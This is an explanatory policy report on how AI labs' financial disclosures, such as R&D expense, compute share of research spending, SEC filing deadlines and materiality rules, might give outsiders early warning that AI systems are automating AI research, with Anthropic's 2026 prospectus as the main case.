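# Financial disclosures as early warning signals of automated AI research

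## Automated AI research and the spending it leaves behind

Automated AI research is AI research and development that AI systems carry out with little human labour per task. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already use them to write code, run experiments and grade results for their successors. This work requires compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which is one of these companies' largest costs. Some of that spending appears in public financial reports. If automation changes how a company uses its chips, the change may also appear there, and outsiders who know where to look might notice it before the effects of the research appear.

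### What AI systems are taking over

Research on a new model runs in a cycle. Researchers propose an idea, such as a different way to filter training data, then write the code and assemble the data to test it. They run the experiment, often across many machines that need watching, and use the results to decide what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in roughly this way. Ideas that survive small experiments go into a large training run, which a company plans months ahead and reserves hardware for. Evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, goes on throughout.

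AI can help with any step in this cycle, such as suggesting hypotheses, or run the whole cycle itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It separates the tasks of research scientists, such as choosing hypotheses and dividing up compute, from those of research engineers, such as writing code and keeping experiments running. At the time, AI helped most with the engineering. One company employee at the workshop said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Anthropic has since published measurements of how much of its research its models do.

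An engineer who accepts a model's suggestions line by line is still doing the research. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Research becomes automated when an agent takes a goal, writes the experiment, runs it and reports the result. The engineer's time appears in the company's accounts as salary, while the agent's appears as spending on chip-hours.

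### Why outsiders want notice

Participants at the Georgetown workshop had two main concerns about automated AI research. Researchers who do less of the work themselves understand less of it and catch fewer of its faults, and faster progress leaves everyone else less time to react. Toner and colleagues add a third possibility, "major strategic surprise," in which a company's research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but most agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for.

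In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies raised the same worry, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined their case in a 2026 report and found the risks uncertain but serious enough to justify preparation. IFP wants companies to share information including how they divide their compute among training, other research and commercial use, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. The law requires companies to disclose almost none of this.

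AI companies disclose some information about automated research voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. But a company that volunteers figures also chooses the definitions, and it can stop publishing them. Financial statements are less informative about research, but they are worth examining because they are much harder to withhold.

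### Six uses of compute and where their cost goes

A lab's compute has six main uses. Final training runs turn a design and a body of data into the model the company will release. Experiments test ideas at smaller scale, and many of them fail. Models generate training data, for instance by writing problems and grading answers. Research agents use compute whenever they read, reason or write code. The rest serves paying customers and free users. Serving users and running agents are both inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, but the company runs the agents for its own purposes.

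It is hard to separate the compute used by agents from the compute used by experiments. An agent may use little compute for its own reasoning and then launch an experiment that uses a hundred times as much. A measure of how much research AI systems direct should attribute that experiment to the agent, but a company that counts only the agent's own inference will record it under another category.

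Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This spending appears on the income statement, which starts with revenue. The company subtracts cost of revenue, which is what it spent to deliver what customers bought, to get gross profit. It then subtracts research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration expenses to get its operating profit or loss.

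OpenAI's 2025 accounts, for example, group costs by purpose, so chips and salaries are combined in each line. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the blogger Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them. The technology site TechSpot lists revenue of $13.07 billion, cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, research and development of $19.18 billion, sales and marketing of $5.73 billion, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Of the research figure, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, a supplier of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

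Now take an invented lab with revenue of $10 billion. It rents $10 billion of compute in a year and divides it like this:

| Use of compute | Cost | Line in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $1.5 billion | Research and development |
| Experiments | $3 billion | Research and development |
| Generating training data | $1 billion | Research and development |
| Agents doing research | $0.5 billion | Research and development |
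| Serving paying customers | $3 billion | Cost of revenue |
| Serving free users | $1 billion | Sales and marketing |

The lab also pays its researchers $2 billion, spends $1 billion on advertising and sales staff, and spends $1 billion on administration. Its research expense is therefore $8 billion, of which compute makes up 75%. Total costs are $14 billion and the operating loss is $4 billion.

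A lab can count the cost of serving free users as marketing because a free service is how it finds paying customers. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, inferred from two conflicting press reports that OpenAI does this. One put OpenAI's marketing costs at $300 million for 2024. The other gave $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and called that nearly double the 2024 total. They concluded that only the larger figures included compute for free users. The leaked accounts put 2024 marketing at $1.11 billion, which fits their conclusion. If the invented lab put the same $1 billion under cost of revenue instead, its loss would not change, but its gross profit would fall from $7 billion to $6 billion.

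If the lab buys chips instead of renting them, it spreads the expense over the years it expects to use them. Suppose it buys $4 billion of chips on the last day of the year and expects to use them for four years. None of the payment is an expense in the year of purchase. The lab records the chips as a capital asset on its balance sheet and the payment as capital expenditure in its cash flow statement. In each of the next four years, it divides $1 billion of depreciation among the expense lines for the activities that use the chips. If research takes up 60% of the chips' time, this adds $0.6 billion a year to research expense.

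Suppose the lab raises its spending on research agents from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. If it funds the increase by cutting other experiments from $3 billion to $2 billion, research expense stays at $8 billion and the income statement does not change. If it instead takes the $1 billion from what it spends on serving free users, marketing expense halves and research expense rises to $9 billion. That change is visible, but a longer final training run would produce the same figures. If it cuts researchers' pay by $1 billion, the compute share of its research spending rises from 75% to 87.5%. This is the sort of change an economist would most like to see, but total research expense again stays at $8 billion.

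Companies can disclose more than the standard line items. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, divided $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026 by use. Most went to research and development and, by the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Even this breakdown combines spending on agents, experiments and training runs in one figure.

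### Three tests of an early warning signal

A reported figure, however accurate or interesting, has to pass three tests to count as an early warning that automated research is starting to advance a company's models faster than outsiders can follow or respond.

A financial figure gives early warning only if it changes before the event, and spending data may change too late. Toner and colleagues list the distribution of research spending among indicators that may trail automation, and Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics they propose measure automation that has already happened. Spending could still change after agents are adopted but before the consequences follow. Some workshop participants expected such a gap because they thought systems good at AI research would need further data and trial and error before they had large effects elsewhere. But if one human task holds everything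 else back, automating it could speed up research dramatically while barely changing any metric.

The figure must be **specific**, meaning that it moves more in response to automated research than to other causes. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute as a share of research spending, and list other reasons it could change: bigger training runs, changes in chip prices, and waste. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab is or is not automating its research, and then sees its research expense jump. If such jumps occur in 90% of automating labs and 80% of the others, the observer's estimate should rise only from 50% to 53%. If they occur in 80% of automating labs and 20% of the others, it should rise to 80%. The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two rates, so even a large increase is very weak evidence if every growing lab shows one.

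**Timeliness.** The figure must reach the public while there is still time to act. Anthropic's prospectus appeared in late October 2026 with full statements only for the period to the end of June. Some readers suspected the company of hiding its third quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was not enough time to prepare full statements to the required standard. Whether a four-month delay is tolerable depends on how fast events move. IFP notes that OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated full automation by 2028, which would leave time for several quarterly reports. In the worst scenarios IFP considers, large jumps in capability come every week or every day, and quarterly reports would be too slow to help.

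### The hypothesis in four steps

The claim that financial reports can warn of automated research is really a chain of four claims:

1. Automation raises the return on research compute.
2. The company shifts compute toward research in response.
3. The shift changes a number that the company reports.
4. Outsiders can read that change correctly.

How much automation raises the return on compute depends on how easily research labour and compute can substitute for each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, more labour can make up for fewer experiments. When σ is near zero, each is useless without the other. In the commonly used constant-elasticity formula, a 1% increase in research labour raises the return on an extra unit of compute by *s*/σ percent, where *s* is the percentage by which the same increase in labour raises research output. If *s*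 is 0.5, the return rises by 1% when σ is 0.5 but by only 0.25% when σ is 2. When σ is low, compute eventually becomes the bottleneck. Further labour then adds almost nothing to output, *s* falls toward zero, and the return on compute is already close to its maximum.

Nobody knows σ well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it in two ways. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero. They say that the data on research compute and wages limit their analysis.

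Their framing leaves out that AI labour itself runs on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how, as technology improves, each unit of compute supplies more research work and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. This gives a second reason for the return on research compute to rise. The model does not cover how a lab should divide its chips between agents, experiments and training, so theory gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The practical evidence consists of Anthropic's records of its agents' work and any measurements of faster progress as a result.

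A higher return on research gives a company a reason to move compute there, but customers and investors also have claims on those chips. *Efficiency vs Capability* simply assumes that a developer allocates labour and compute to maximise research output. There is some evidence that Anthropic intends to prioritise this research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop" (using AI to improve AI) the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's own figures on compute allocation are more direct evidence of a shift, since a company may not use its chips as it intends.

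As the hypothetical lab shows, a shift between two kinds of research can be invisible when both are reported on the same line. The accounting rules for research expense, chip purchases, leases and cloud contracts determine which shifts appear in financial statements, and in which period. For example, a company that signs a large cloud contract commits to spending long before most of the cost appears on its income statement.

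Even when automated research changes a financial figure, the change is no use to a reader who cannot tell what caused it. Independent analysts have used public sources to estimate how labs divide their compute between customers and research, and later disclosures can be used to check some of those estimates. Anthropic is the best case for a fuller check because in 2026 it published both audited accounts and measurements from inside its own research.

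## Who must report, how often, and what counts as material

Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, so it must publish accounts. Its main competitors are either private or part of larger companies, and US law requires them to publish much less about their AI research.

### Listed, owned and private labs

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. The reports contain the company's accounts, management's explanation of them and the main risks to the business. Anthropic does little besides develop and sell AI models, so its accounts cover a single AI lab.

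Google DeepMind publishes no such reports of its own. Its parent, Alphabet, reports for the whole group, which mixes the lab's costs with those of search, YouTube and everything else. Meta's AI lab and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, are in the same position. Accounting rules require a group to give separate figures for its larger segments, but the segments follow the way management reviews the business. Alphabet's are Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, and it reports the shared cost of developing its general AI models outside all three, along with other corporate costs. A group's size also makes shifts between research projects harder for outsiders to see. Moving $1 billion between projects involves 10% of revenue at the invented lab of the previous section, but 0.25% at a group with revenue of $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's in 2025.

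OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish accounts. Microsoft, which owns a large stake, includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results, but that figure doesn't show what OpenAI spends on research. OpenAI may soon have to disclose more. It confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). A company can keep its draft prospectus private while SEC staff review it, and only has to publish it 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October, so the SEC had a draft for almost five months before the public saw any of it.

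### Deadlines and the longest delay

The annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is unaudited and covers each of the first three quarters. No separate form covers the fourth quarter, so a reader works out its figures by subtracting the nine-month totals from the full-year totals.

Large, established companies must file their annual report within 60 days of the end of the year and each quarterly report within 40 days of the end of the quarter. Anthropic has 90 days and 45 days, because the shorter deadlines apply only after a company has reported publicly for a year. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, classes it as a "non-accelerated filer", a category made up mostly of small companies.

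Suppose Anthropic had moved a large block of chips to agent-run research on 1 October 2026. The change would fall in the fourth quarter, and the annual report that covers it is due on 31 March 2027, 181 days later. That is the longest delay under the current rules:

| Report | Deadline for Anthropic now | Longest delay for Anthropic | Longest delay for a large, established company |
|---|---|---|---|
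| Annual (10-K) | 90 days after year end | 181 days | 151 days |
| Quarterly (10-Q) | 45 days after quarter end | 136 days | 131 days |
| Event-driven (8-K) | 4 business days after the event | About a week | About a week |

Large companies usually announce their results before the deadline, which can cut the worst case to about four months. But these figures hold only if a reader can spot the change in the first report that covers it. If a lab starts spending an extra $1 billion a quarter on 15 December, only about $0.18 billion falls in the fourth quarter. The full amount first appears in the report for January to March, which a new filer like Anthropic can publish in mid-May, five months after the change.

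Form 8-K is much faster, but it is required only for a fixed list of events, including bankruptcies, major acquisitions, departures of senior executives and material cybersecurity incidents. A decision to hand more research to AI isn't on the list. Companies may also use the form to report other news.

### The proposal for half-yearly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a single half-yearly report alongside the annual one, instead of quarterly reports. The proposal had not become a rule by 24 November, when Schrand, Zhu and colleagues argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

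More than 200,000 people commented on the proposal and 99% of them opposed it, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) by Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change. The SEC's chairman thought the letters misunderstood the proposal, and the campaign expects the agency to go ahead. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also objected, as did two US bodies for financial advisers and planners. They warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026).

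If the filing deadlines stay as they are, the change would raise the longest possible delay before a shift at an AI lab appears in a filing from 181 days to 273, or from 151 to 243 for a large, established company. For example, a shift at Anthropic on 1 July would first appear in the annual report due the following 31 March, after 273 days instead of 136.

Half-yearly reporting would also leave fewer reports to read before 2028, when the lab leaders estimate full automation will happen. Under the current rules, Anthropic must file an annual report in March 2027 and quarterly reports in May, August and November. Under half-yearly reporting, it would file only in March and August.

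The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970, when it introduced the current quarterly form. This time each company would choose how often to report. In *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, Persson (2026) thinks this may leave the market less standardised. If one lab reported every three months and another every six, an outsider could no longer compare their spending quarter by quarter.

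### What makes a fact material

Much of what companies must tell investors, even in an annual report, depends on whether it is material. The US Supreme Court set the test for materiality in two cases.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that two companies had asked shareholders to approve a takeover while leaving out facts about how far the buyer already controlled its target. A lower court had treated any fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available.

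*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a maker of industrial materials, had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were under way, and was sued by shareholders who had sold before the merger. The court applied the *TSC* test and added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. A 2% chance of losing half a company's value is the same expected loss as a certain loss of 1%. The court set no cut-off, so the test is more a guide to judgment than a formula.

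On this reasoning, a company like Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss the prospect of fully automated research as immaterial. Even someone who thinks it unlikely in the next few years would expect it to transform the business if it happened. The company could much more easily dismiss a modest rise in the number of experiments that agents run, unless management expects it to lead to larger changes.

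The materiality test concerns investors, though, and the public may care about different things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. That status doesn't change what counts as material under securities law, so a development that endangered outsiders without much affecting the share price might not count.

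Companies don't have to disclose every material fact. In *Basic* the court noted that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading" under the main anti-fraud rule. The duty has to come from somewhere else, and for automated research the two main candidates are both in Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain.

### Known trends and risk factors

Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires management to discuss the company's results and finances. Management must describe any known trend or uncertainty that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, as well as trends that affect the company's need for cash. Under SEC guidance, management first assesses whether the trend is likely to continue or the event to occur. If it concludes that this is not reasonably likely, it need not disclose the trend or event. If it cannot reach that conclusion, it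 must assume the trend will continue or the event will occur and disclose it, unless a material effect is not reasonably likely even then.

Item 303 also requires management to explain material changes in the accounts, in both numbers and words. Since 2021 the requirement has expressly included cases where "material changes within a line item offset one another." A company therefore can't always skip the explanation because a total has stayed the same.

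Item 105 requires companies to list the material factors that make their shares risky. They update the list in their quarterly reports when the risks change materially. Companies tend to write long lists, partly because a warning offers some protection if things go wrong. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a fault that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. In its next two quarterly reports, it reported no material changes to its risk factors. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this in 2021. The same reasoning would apply to a lab that warned it might fail to notice its research accelerating when it had already failed to notice once.

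Investors' ability to sue over an omission depends partly on which document it is in. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, although one of its businesses stored high-sulphur fuel. The Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even when Item 303 required the information. They must show that the omission made some other statement misleading. The SEC can still take action over a pure omission. Investors also have a stronger claim if the omission is in a prospectus, because a separate law lets them sue when a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be thorough in its prospectus than it will have in an ordinary quarterly report.

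### A lab doubles its automated research at no extra cost

Suppose AI agents direct $1 billion of the invented lab's $6 billion of research compute one year and $2 billion the next, while the lab's total costs stay the same. Does the lab have to tell investors about the change?

A company could argue that its increased use of agents to design experiments is not material. Revenue, expenses and cash are unchanged. A chip-hour costs the same whether a person or an agent designed the experiment, so the company's accounting system may not record the difference. Investors already know that AI labs use their own models for research, so a further rise may add little to the total mix of information. Management can also honestly believe that agents' experiments are no more productive than those they replaced, in which case there is no reasonably likely effect on income to discuss.

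The argument for disclosure rests on what management expects. Suppose it believes that the extra automation will bring the lab's next model out three months early, and that the model will earn $2 billion a year. Three months of those sales come to $0.5 billion, or 5% of the lab's $10 billion revenue. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, 5% is an acceptable rough starting point for judging materiality, though smaller amounts can also be material. The lab therefore knows of a trend that is reasonably likely to change its revenue, and should disclose it even if costs are flat. The same would be true if it expected the automation to cause a serious safety failure or to require far more chips the following year.

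The case for disclosure also depends on what the lab gave up to keep its costs flat. If it cut $1 billion in researchers' pay and spent the money on compute for agents, an eighth of its research expense would have moved from pay to compute. That looks like the kind of offsetting change that Item 303 covers, and the lab would have a hard time justifying not disclosing it. If agents only took over experiments that people used to direct, the case is much weaker, because the lab bought the same thing from the same suppliers.

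A lab must disclose automated research if management expects it to have a material effect on the business, or if compute has replaced a material amount of pay. Otherwise it probably doesn't have to. Even when disclosure is required, outsiders may learn very little from it. A lab whose labour costs haven't changed could probably comply by writing that it increasingly uses its own models in research and expects this to speed up development. That statement would be true whether agents' share of the work had risen by a tenth or doubled. A lab inside Alphabet could avoid disclosure even more easily, because management would judge the effect against the whole group's income.

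### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A list this long is uncomfortably close to the flood of information that the Supreme Court worried about in *TSC*, and the passages on automated research are a small part of it.

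The safety risks in Anthropic's S-1 include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, "which could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm." This wording links a danger to the public to a cost for shareholders, which is what matters under the materiality test.

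The same development is also Anthropic's commercial plan, if Mowshowitz is right that the prospectus puts "closing the loop" at the core of the business. A company that tells investors this would struggle to argue later that progress toward the goal is immaterial, so it would have less room to stay silent than a company that had never mentioned the goal.

Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models as a fairly ordinary problem. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, so the two were probably judging them by different standards.

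The most informative statement came a week later, in an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November. The company wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on which safety measures its models need as they become more capable. Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

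This does well on two of the three tests for an early warning. It is specific, because it names AI as the cause of the acceleration, and timely, because Anthropic published it before the event. It is harder to judge from one case whether it reliably changes before the event. It gives no date or probability, and Anthropic wrote the definition and can revise it.

The same amendment contained the accounts for July to September, only 33 days after the quarter ended. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Item 303 requires this sort of explanation, but it covers only why the compute was expensive, and a reader looking for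 automated research would also want to know what the compute was used for.

These updates came quickly in large part because of the share sale. By law, a prospectus must be accurate when it takes effect, so a company has a strong reason to keep correcting it until then. That pressure ended with the listing. If Anthropic crossed its threshold in December 2026, securities law would not generally require it to disclose this before the annual report due on 31 March 2027.

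## Research and development expense

Anthropic's first annual report will include a line for research and development expense. If AI agents are taking over its research, that line should include their cost as well as the pay of the people who work with them. But the line includes only what a company classifies as research, and accounting rules give the company some choice in how to do that.

### What counts as research

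US companies account for research and development under ASC 730, a rule whose core dates from 1974. According to the accounting firm KPMG's summary, *Research and development* (2025), research is a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new or much better product or process. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design, and includes building and testing prototypes. The costs include researchers' pay, materials, outside services and the depreciation of equipment. An AI lab's spending on experiments, training runs and research agents fits these definitions.

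The rule excludes routine changes to existing products, even improvements, as well as market research and work on a company's own selling or administrative processes. An agent that tests a new training method is therefore doing research, while one that drafts sales emails is not. An agent's work fixing bugs in a chatbot could be classified either way.

Companies must expense research costs as they incur them, because nobody knows whether the work will earn a return. The main exception is for purchased assets that have another use. A chip can serve customers after an experiment ends, so a lab can capitalise it (record it as an asset) and spread the cost over time. Companies also delay expensing advance payments. PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for drug companies, treats advance payments for research materials or equipment as prepayments until the supplier delivers. By the same logic, a lab that pays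 $2 billion now for next year's cloud capacity reports no research expense for it until next year.

### When training costs become an asset

Separate accounting rules for software could let a lab move some training costs out of research and development expense. A model that customers can reach only over the internet counts as internal-use software, even though they pay for it, according to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026). Once management has committed the money and the project will probably succeed, the company must capitalise the direct costs of building the software. It then expenses them over the years it expects to use the software, possibly as part of cost of revenue.

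Labs have good grounds for not capitalizing training costs. Cloud capacity generally counts as a direct cost only if the company dedicates it to one software project, and labs move chips between projects. It is also hard to say in advance that a frontier training run will probably succeed. If customers license a model and run it themselves, a different rule requires the company to expense everything until it has shown that the product is technically feasible, which often happens late.

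OpenAI's research expense was so large in 2025 that the company probably expenses most of its training costs. A change in accounting practice could still mislead readers. If the hypothetical lab in the first section capitalised the $1.5 billion cost of its final training runs, its reported research expense would fall from $8 billion to $6.5 billion, even though its research had not changed. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, considered making companies publish a yearly reconciliation of their capitalised software costs, but KPMG notes that it decided to require less.

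The same rules cover agents that write software. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* advises companies to capitalise an agent's cost only where they can tie it directly to an eligible project. In one of its examples, a company prepays for a million AI credits. In one month it uses 200,000 to build a new application, 100,000 to maintain old software and 50,000 on general research. It may capitalise the cost of the 200,000, but it expenses the other 150,000 and keeps the unused 650,000 as a prepayment. A single agent session can mix all three kinds of work, and if the company has no sound way to divide the cost, it may have to expense all of it.

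Most large companies outside the US follow an international standard, IAS 38, which treats development differently. Research is still an immediate expense. But a company *must* capitalise development costs once it can show all of the following:

- the project is technically feasible;
- it intends to finish the project;
- it can use or sell the result;
- the result will probably bring in money;
- it has the resources to finish;
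- it can measure the costs reliably.

Under international accounting rules, a company that can't tell where a project's research ended and development began treats all of the project's spending as research. In practice, management has a lot of discretion because it judges when a model became technically feasible. Two labs could do identical work and report quite different research expense if one follows US rules and the other follows international ones.

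### Which line gets the cost

Even when a cost is clearly an expense, a company may be able to choose which line of the income statement it goes on. According to KPMG, US rules don't specify a line for the expensed cost of internal-use software, though many companies that sell online access to their software put that cost under research and development.

Training a new model is easy to classify, but retraining a released one is harder. Under the rules for licensed software, retraining is an enhancement if it gives the model new abilities, and maintenance if it only keeps existing abilities up to date. KPMG says accountants will often need the developers' help to decide. Product engineering is also hard to classify, because the work that keeps a chatbot running overlaps with the work that improves it.

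For automated research, the method of allocating shared costs probably matters most for internal model use. The company runs its models for every department and has to divide the cost among them. Suppose the cost is $1 billion a year, and researchers are 25% of the staff but account for 80% of the use. Dividing by headcount charges research $0.25 billion, while dividing by use charges it $0.8 billion. Under the headcount method, research agents could use ten times as much compute and the research line would still receive only a quarter of the increase in cost. The rest would appear as higher costs in sales, administration and customer service.

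Companies have to apply their accounting methods consistently or explain a material change, so trends in one lab's R&D expense are more reliable than comparisons between labs.

### Research intensity and the compute share

Analysts usually measure research expense as a share of revenue, a ratio known as research intensity. It was 147% for OpenAI in 2025 and is 80% for the invented lab. But it is a poor indicator of automated research at a company whose revenue is growing rapidly. If the invented lab doubled its research expense to $16 billion while its revenue tripled to $30 billion, its research intensity would fall to 53%. A drop in revenue would raise the ratio even if the company's research didn't change.

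The ratio of an expense to revenue can also rise because of higher prices. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers both research and customers, reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. This spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. At least part of that rise was due to price, given how much more Anthropic paid for short-term compute.

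The compute share of research spending avoids the problem with revenue. Chan and colleagues, who call it the capital share, define it as:

**Compute share = compute cost of research ÷ total research and development spending × 100**

Total research and development expense includes pay, compute and all other research and development costs. As AI takes over work from people, spending on compute should grow relative to pay. Chan and colleagues rate the measure as highly feasible. Companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes, standard tax definitions could help make their figures comparable, and separating compute from pay is simple accounting.

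That argument is reasonable for a company calculating its own ratio, but an outsider has to guess the ratio. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, or 42% of its research expense. However, the leaked accounts show that $10.59 billion of research expense went to Microsoft. If all of that was for compute, the share was at least 55%. Microsoft's bill may have covered other things, but with a gap of 13 percentage points between the two figures, an outsider could miss a lot of automation.

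The ratio also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with agents. The table starts from the invented lab and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Research compute | Researchers' pay | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | $2 billion | 75.0% |
| Agents replace 15% of pay at equal cost | $6.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 78.8% |
| Final training runs cost twice as much | $7.5 billion | $2 billion | 78.9% |
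| Chip prices rise by 25% | $7.5 billion | $2 billion | 78.9% |
| Agent spending and researchers' pay both double | $6.5 billion | $4 billion | 61.9% |

Automation, a bigger training run and more expensive chips all have almost the same effect on how R&D expense is split between compute and pay. Pay in dollars helps distinguish them, because it falls only when agents replace people. But a fast-growing lab usually hires, so its pay would more often grow slowly than fall.

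The effect of chip prices depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. The table assumes that the lab buys the same quantity at the higher price, as it would if σ were zero. In the constant-elasticity model, a 25% price rise multiplies the ratio of compute spending to pay by 1.25 to the power (1 − σ). The compute share rises to 77% if σ is 0.5, stays at 75% if σ is 1, and falls to about 71% if σ is 2. Without a good estimate of σ, an outsider can't correct the share for prices.

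In the last row of the table, the compute share falls as automation increases, which is more worrying for anyone hoping for a warning. Chan and colleagues think human labour should become more valuable before full automation, since AI tools make researchers more productive while some tasks still need people. Labs might then keep hiring and bid up pay until quite late. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the compute share alongside a breakdown of compute by activity, which would help separate spending on agents from spending on training.

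### The new US expense table

A new accounting standard will soon give outsiders part of what they need. The FASB issued ASU 2024-03 in November 2024, and it applies to all companies with public shareholders and those preparing to sell shares to the public. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains how it works. In a note to the accounts, a company must take each expense line that mixes different kinds of cost and show how much of it was:

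1. purchases of inventory;
2. employee compensation;
3. depreciation;
4. amortisation of intangible assets, such as licensed data;
5. depletion of oil, gas and other natural resources.

Certain costs that companies already have to disclose, such as impairment losses, also get their own rows. The company combines the remaining costs into a total called "other items", which it describes in words but need not break down into amounts. It may use reasonable estimates and leave out immaterial items.

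Employee compensation is the useful row for detecting automated research. It covers employees' wages, bonuses, benefits and share awards, but not fees for contractors who write or grade training data, which go under other items. Share awards could distort the row at a lab like Anthropic, because granting the same number of new shares adds a larger expense after the share price has risen.

The standard takes effect for years beginning after 15 December 2026, and a year later for quarterly reports. Deloitte says companies with a calendar year will publish their first tables in their annual reports for 2027. Anthropic will probably face the shorter deadline for large companies by then, so its report would be due at the end of February 2028. Its first quarterly table would follow in May 2028. Companies can adopt the standard early, but some have asked for more time. The FASB's chair, Richard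 Jones, said in June 2026 that the date had not moved (Bloomberg Law, *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline*, 2026). If full automation arrives when the lab leaders expect, outsiders will have very few of these tables to compare by then.

Another standard, ASU 2023-07, took effect for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2023, and for quarterly reports a year later. It requires a company, even one with a single segment, to publish each segment's significant expenses if the company regularly gives them to its top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, and includes them in the segment's profit or loss.

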